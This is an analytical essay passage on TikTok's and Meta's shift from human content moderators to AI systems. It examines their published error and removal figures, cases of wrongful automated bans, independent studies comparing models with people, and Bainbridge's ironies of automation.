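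At TikTok, it is harder to tell how many moderators AI has replaced. In late 2025, the company put more than 400 trust and safety jobs in London at risk (Nation.Cymru, *TikTok fails to ease MPs' concerns over AI moderation*, 2025). TikTok told MPs that most of the people affected were not front-line moderators, according to LBC. It cut more trust and safety jobs in July 2026, which it called a reorganisation and did not attribute to AI (The Straits Times, *TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year*, 2026). In Dublin, about 300 jobs were to go even after TikTok created 320 new ones. The Irish Times' *TikTok starts offering redundancy agreements to staff in Dublin* (2026) does not give the number of moderators' jobs among them.

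Israel (2026) reports in *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* that some of the work has moved elsewhere. A moderator who loses her job in Dublin may therefore have been replaced by software or a moderator in another country, or not replaced at all.

#### TikTok's figures

TikTok removed more than 188 million videos in the second quarter of 2026, over 97% of them with automated detection (Elton, 2026, *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI*). The remaining 3% or so would be up to 5.6 million videos, or about 62,000 a day, and moderators also have to watch the videos they decide to leave up. *TikTok boss defends AI use* (Jacobs) gives a lower figure, up to 85%, for removals that needed no human input. Part of the gap may be videos that software detected and a person then confirmed.

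Ali Law, a TikTok policy director, told Jacobs that newer models can distinguish a knife in a cooking video from one in a violent encounter. He also sent MPs figures on misinformation, which TikTok (2026) compared with those from a year earlier.

| | Last quarter of 2024 | Last quarter of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed for misinformation | 1.30 million | 2.80 million |
| Removed within 24 hours | 87.8% | 93.7% |
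| Removed before anyone watched | 80.1% | 93% |

These figures imply that the number of misinformation videos watched by at least one person before removal fell from about 258,000 to 196,000, even though TikTok removed more than twice as many videos. Fast removal matters a great deal when a video promotes a false cancer cure, and no affordable number of human reviewers could match that speed.

But the figures don't show how many of the 2.8 million removals were mistakes. They also don't show whether TikTok now had more misinformation or less, which is what the MPs had asked. Removals could double because there was twice as much misinformation, because the software found more of it, or because the software had become stricter. The MPs had complained in November 2025 that TikTok promised safer moderation without sharing the data or risk assessment behind the promise.

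### Thirteen per cent fewer mistakes

In November 2026, Meta told the Guardian that on average its newer AI systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people when enforcing against violating content, and found 10% more actual violations. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, reproduces the statement.

Suppose human reviewers remove 1,000 posts, 100 of them wrongly. On the simplest reading of Meta's figures, AI reviewing the same material would remove 990 violations instead of 900, and 87 harmless posts instead of 100. Precision would rise from 90% to about 92%. Changing a threshold rarely improves both counts, so such a system would be better at telling violations from harmless posts.

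Meta called these its latest results, but it had given the same two figures by June, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. The systems may have kept the same lead over people for five months, or Meta may have repeated an old result. Meta had also recently told staff to switch from Google's Gemini to its own model, Muse Spark, and it didn't say in the statement which model it had tested.

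#### Averages

An average can improve while the hardest decisions get worse. In this invented example, people and AI each make 10,000 decisions.

| | Mistakes by people | Mistakes by AI |
|---|---|---|
| 9,000 decisions about scams and spam | 300 | 185 |
| 1,000 decisions about health claims and satire | 200 | 250 |
| All 10,000 decisions | 500 | 435 |

The AI makes 13% fewer mistakes overall but 25% more on health claims and satire. A company with these results should use the AI to review scams and leave everything else to people.

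Meta's examples suggest that its results vary. Meta reported in March that its systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. If that result is part of the 13% average, their results on some other subjects must be below 13%, and they may do worse than people on some. All of Meta's March examples concerned scams, impersonation, stolen accounts or sexual solicitation, and none concerned health.

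Meta says its new AI systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with its earlier coverage of about 80 languages. That could be a large gain for people whose language had no moderators. But a system that can make decisions in a language may still make them badly, and Meta has not published error rates for each language.

#### The answer key

To count mistakes, Meta needs a correct answer for every test post. It could have paid specialists to study each post slowly, which would make the comparison meaningful, or it could have used other reviewers' decisions. According to heise, Meta trained its models partly on human reviewers' decisions in appeals. If similar decisions also served as the correct answers, the test mostly measured how well the AI imitates those reviewers, including any mistakes they shared.

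The labels used to check moderation could become even less independent of it once Meta uses AI to help measure prevalence. If the same kind of model decides which posts to remove and then labels the sample used to estimate what was missed, violating posts in slang it can't interpret will be left out of both the removals and the estimate.

#### The people in the comparison

Meta doesn't say how long its human reviewers had for each post, and a moderator with 19 seconds is a weak baseline. In the main experiment by Sultan and colleagues, people with no time limit made about 10% fewer mistakes than people with six seconds. The participants were members of the public, so the figure doesn't apply directly to moderators. But it is close enough to 13% that Meta might have got much of the same improvement by giving its moderators more time.

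Meta can fairly reply that its alternative to AI is the moderators it can afford, who don't have an hour for each post. That is a good argument for using AI on most of the queue, but it doesn't support the broader claim that AI judges better than people do.

#### The number of decisions

A lower error rate doesn't guarantee fewer errors. If AI makes 13% fewer mistakes per decision but is so cheap that Meta makes 15% more decisions, the total number of mistakes stays about the same.

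Meta also reports that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the content people produced on Facebook and Instagram in one quarter of 2025. People produced hundreds of billions of items that quarter, so 0.1% would be hundreds of millions. Meta presents this figure as a measure of precision, but the figure is wrong removals divided by all content, not by all removals. A company that removes very little would have a low figure even if half its removals were wrong.

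In the following quarter, a bug briefly more than doubled the number of false positives. A software fault can affect every queue in every country on the same day, while a tired moderator's mistakes affect only her own queue.

### What staff and users describe

Meta employees told the Guardian that "skeleton teams" were trying to moderate the company's platforms. They said the AI handled nuance poorly, particularly in languages other than English, and wrongly took down posts. One tried to contact some teams about a problem and found they no longer existed. Harrison Dupré quotes another who said it had become much harder to reach anyone who could help, especially with a complicated case.

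The Financial Times's sources made similar complaints in June, and also said Meta had too few measures of the systems' performance. Meta rejects these accounts. Interviews with employees can't establish an error rate, and people whose colleagues are losing their jobs may be inclined to notice the software's failures. But they are well placed to know whether anyone still fixes its mistakes.

Camille Hanson and her husband ran an English-teaching business from Portugal, with nearly a million followers on Facebook and Instagram. In March 2026, Meta flagged her accounts for deletion, citing fraud and deception. She appealed, and a week later Meta rejected the appeal and told her she couldn't request another review. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) relays the story from the New York Times and describes the appeal as automated. Meta had announced the same month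 that people would keep a key role in this kind of appeal. EU law bars platforms from deciding complaints solely by automated means, so the refusal was probably unlawful if no qualified person supervised it.

Hackers took over the accounts of Athenia Rodney, who runs a group called JuneteenthNY, and Meta then banned her over alleged child exploitation material. A reviewer who saw only that material would probably have banned her too. She needed someone who could look at the login history. She sent identity documents and messaged Meta employees, without success until the New York Times intervened.

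More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a person review appeals. Meta says its older tools, not the new ones, banned the five accounts the newspaper asked about. That is a fair defence of the new models, but the users mainly complained that no person would correct the mistake, which a better model doesn't solve.

#### What campaigners and the Oversight Board want

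The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, argued in 2020 that automated moderation should be temporary, transparent and easy to appeal against. By July 2026 the group had dropped the demand that it be temporary. In *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, York and McSherry (2026) accept that platforms will keep using it and argue that accountability must keep pace. As a warning, they cite documents that the whistleblower Frances Haugen leaked from Meta, which showed that the company's software for detecting terrorist content had wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic posts 77% of the time.

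The Oversight Board's co-chairs were more hopeful about Meta's plan. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues write that advanced models could reduce wrongful removals, spare reviewers some of the worst material and improve moderation in neglected languages. They also warn about sarcasm, coded language, bias and fast-moving crises, and urge Meta to publish its test results for different cultures and conflict zones. Publishing those results would answer several of the objections above with little effort.

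The Oversight Board has begun testing models itself, and its *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) found that some leading models were significantly less likely to criticise restrictive governments when asked to write things like flyers and poems. The test covered only what models write, so it doesn't show that they would also remove such criticism when someone else posts it. Platforms should check for this before using them to moderate political posts. In October, the Board started research for a set of principles on using language models in moderation, announced in *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026).

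### Tests outside the platforms

Few published tests compare language models with trained moderators on the same posts. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi and colleagues, 2025) comes close. It compared how well professional reviewers and models from Google, OpenAI and Meta picked out videos that advertisers would not want to appear beside. The human reviewers were more accurate than every model but cost many times as much as the cheapest ones. Professional reviewers had also produced the answer key, which may have favoured the human reviewers, and all three companies have since released much stronger models.

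Different models can also reach different decisions. In *Model-Dependent Moderation* (2025), Fasching and Lelkes had seven automated systems judge more than a million artificial sentences, and the systems often disagreed about which were hate speech. When a company like Meta replaces one model with another, some posts may therefore become forbidden or permitted even though the rule hasn't changed. A test of the old model is little help in predicting how the new one will treat those posts.

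For health, the closest comparison is OpenAI's HealthBench, in which a language model judged whether chatbots' answers met particular medical criteria. The model agreed with physicians about as well as the physicians agreed with one another. But the physicians often disagreed, and the model was applying criteria that physicians had already written. A reviewer who faces a new claim about a drug has no such criteria.

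#### Do people and AI make the same mistakes?

Adding a human reviewer helps most if she catches the violations the software misses. If each missed 10% of violations, independently of the other, both would miss only 1%.

The experiment by Xu and colleagues suggests much more overlap. People were right on about 29% of the questions that the model got wrong, and wrong on the other 71%. With that much overlap, if software missed 10% of violations, a person checking its work would still miss about 7% of all violations.

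In the test by Wawer and Chudziak, comments that AI reviewers disagreed on also tended to divide people. Hard posts seem to be hard for both, so a platform can't assume that human reviewers will catch what the AI misses, though trained moderators might do better.

Human reviewers add the most when they have knowledge that the software lacks. CyberWell (2026), a non-profit that works against online antisemitism, describes an Instagram video in which a dancing Hitler appears with the words "6 million" and a picture of a juice box. "Juice" sounds like "Jews". A reviewer who doesn't know this code may mistake a celebration of the Holocaust for a tasteless joke. The advantage of human review therefore depends on hiring people with the right knowledge, and a company that cuts specialist teams to save money may lose most of it.

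### The work that stays with people

People still decide whether many claims are true. In March 2026, Meta and TikTok told MPs that they continued to use human fact-checkers in Britain, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Follow-up on Social media, misinformation and harmful algorithms inquiry* (2026). TikTok keeps a video out of its main recommendation feed while fact-checkers assess it, and leaves it out if they can't reach a conclusion. This saves reviewers from guessing, although a patient with a true but unproven story about side effects also loses most of her audience.

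Appeals need someone who can consider information outside the post and overrule the software. If a platform sends an appeal to the same model with the same information, it will probably get the same answer. Letting the user add an explanation helps, but Rodney's case also required someone to check whether her explanation was true.

Auditing takes a lot of labour. If the software's true error rate is 5%, a random sample of 400 decisions will measure it to within about two percentage points. To measure it that precisely for ten kinds of violation in each of 50 languages, a company would need 200,000 reviews. At a minute each, those would take 21 full-time reviewers four weeks. The auditors would also tend to miss many of the mistakes, as people do when mistakes are rare.

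AI review gives more power to the people who write the rules. Software may apply one interpretation of a vague sentence to millions of posts, whereas a thousand moderators will interpret it in many different ways, and some will use common sense to avoid an absurd result. But software can also start applying a corrected rule within minutes. When Facebook stopped removing claims that the coronavirus was man-made, it had to make sure that every moderator knew. A language model needs only the new text, unless its training on old decisions biases it towards the old rule.

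### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what happens to the operators of a factory or power station after engineers automate most of it. The engineers want to remove people from the process because they think people are unreliable. But they can automate only the tasks they understand well enough, so the operators are left with an arbitrary collection of the hardest ones. The operators also have to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

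Bainbridge pointed out that automation makes both of these jobs harder. People can't pay close attention for long to a screen where almost nothing happens. They also lose skills they don't use, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching a machine may be out of practice when it fails. That is also when the situation is most unusual and time is shortest. The first operators of an automated plant learned the work by hand, but the next generation will never have done it. Better automation gives people less practice, so the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training.

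Doctors may already be losing skills this way. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI to help find precancerous growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The two periods involved different patients and other conditions may have changed, so the study doesn't prove that AI caused the decline.

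Unlike power station operators, moderators who receive only hard cases still practise on hard cases every day. But they lose the familiarity with ordinary cases that they need to recognise an unusual post or notice that the software has started removing normal jokes. New recruits lose the easy cases they would have learned the rules from. A company that dismisses its front-line moderators also loses the people it would later have promoted to handle escalations.

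#### More time for hard cases

The reply to Bainbridge is that routine work, such as deleting the same spam 1,200 times a day, also wears out people's judgement. ECNL's *Algorithmic Gatekeepers*, a report on language models and human rights, calls human moderators vital for understanding context but says the work often harms them psychologically. CyberWell says that language models could free human teams to concentrate on complex cases.

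Whether human moderators get more time per item depends on how many of them keep their jobs. The moderator in the section on queues spends ten seconds on each of 1,200 easy items and 56 seconds on each of 300 hard ones. If software takes all the easy items, she has 96 seconds for each hard one. If her employer then cuts the staff by 42%, the remaining moderators are back to 56 seconds. If it cuts the staff by 80%, to match the fall in the number of items, each remaining moderator gets 1,500 hard items a shift and has 19 seconds for each. The company could truthfully say that its people concentrate on the most complex cases, even though those cases would get about a third of the time they got before.

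Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impossible. A platform could give moderators similar practice by sending them some ordinary posts without the AI's decision. Half an hour of this in an eight-hour shift would take only about 6% of their time, and their answers would also serve as a blind check on the AI.
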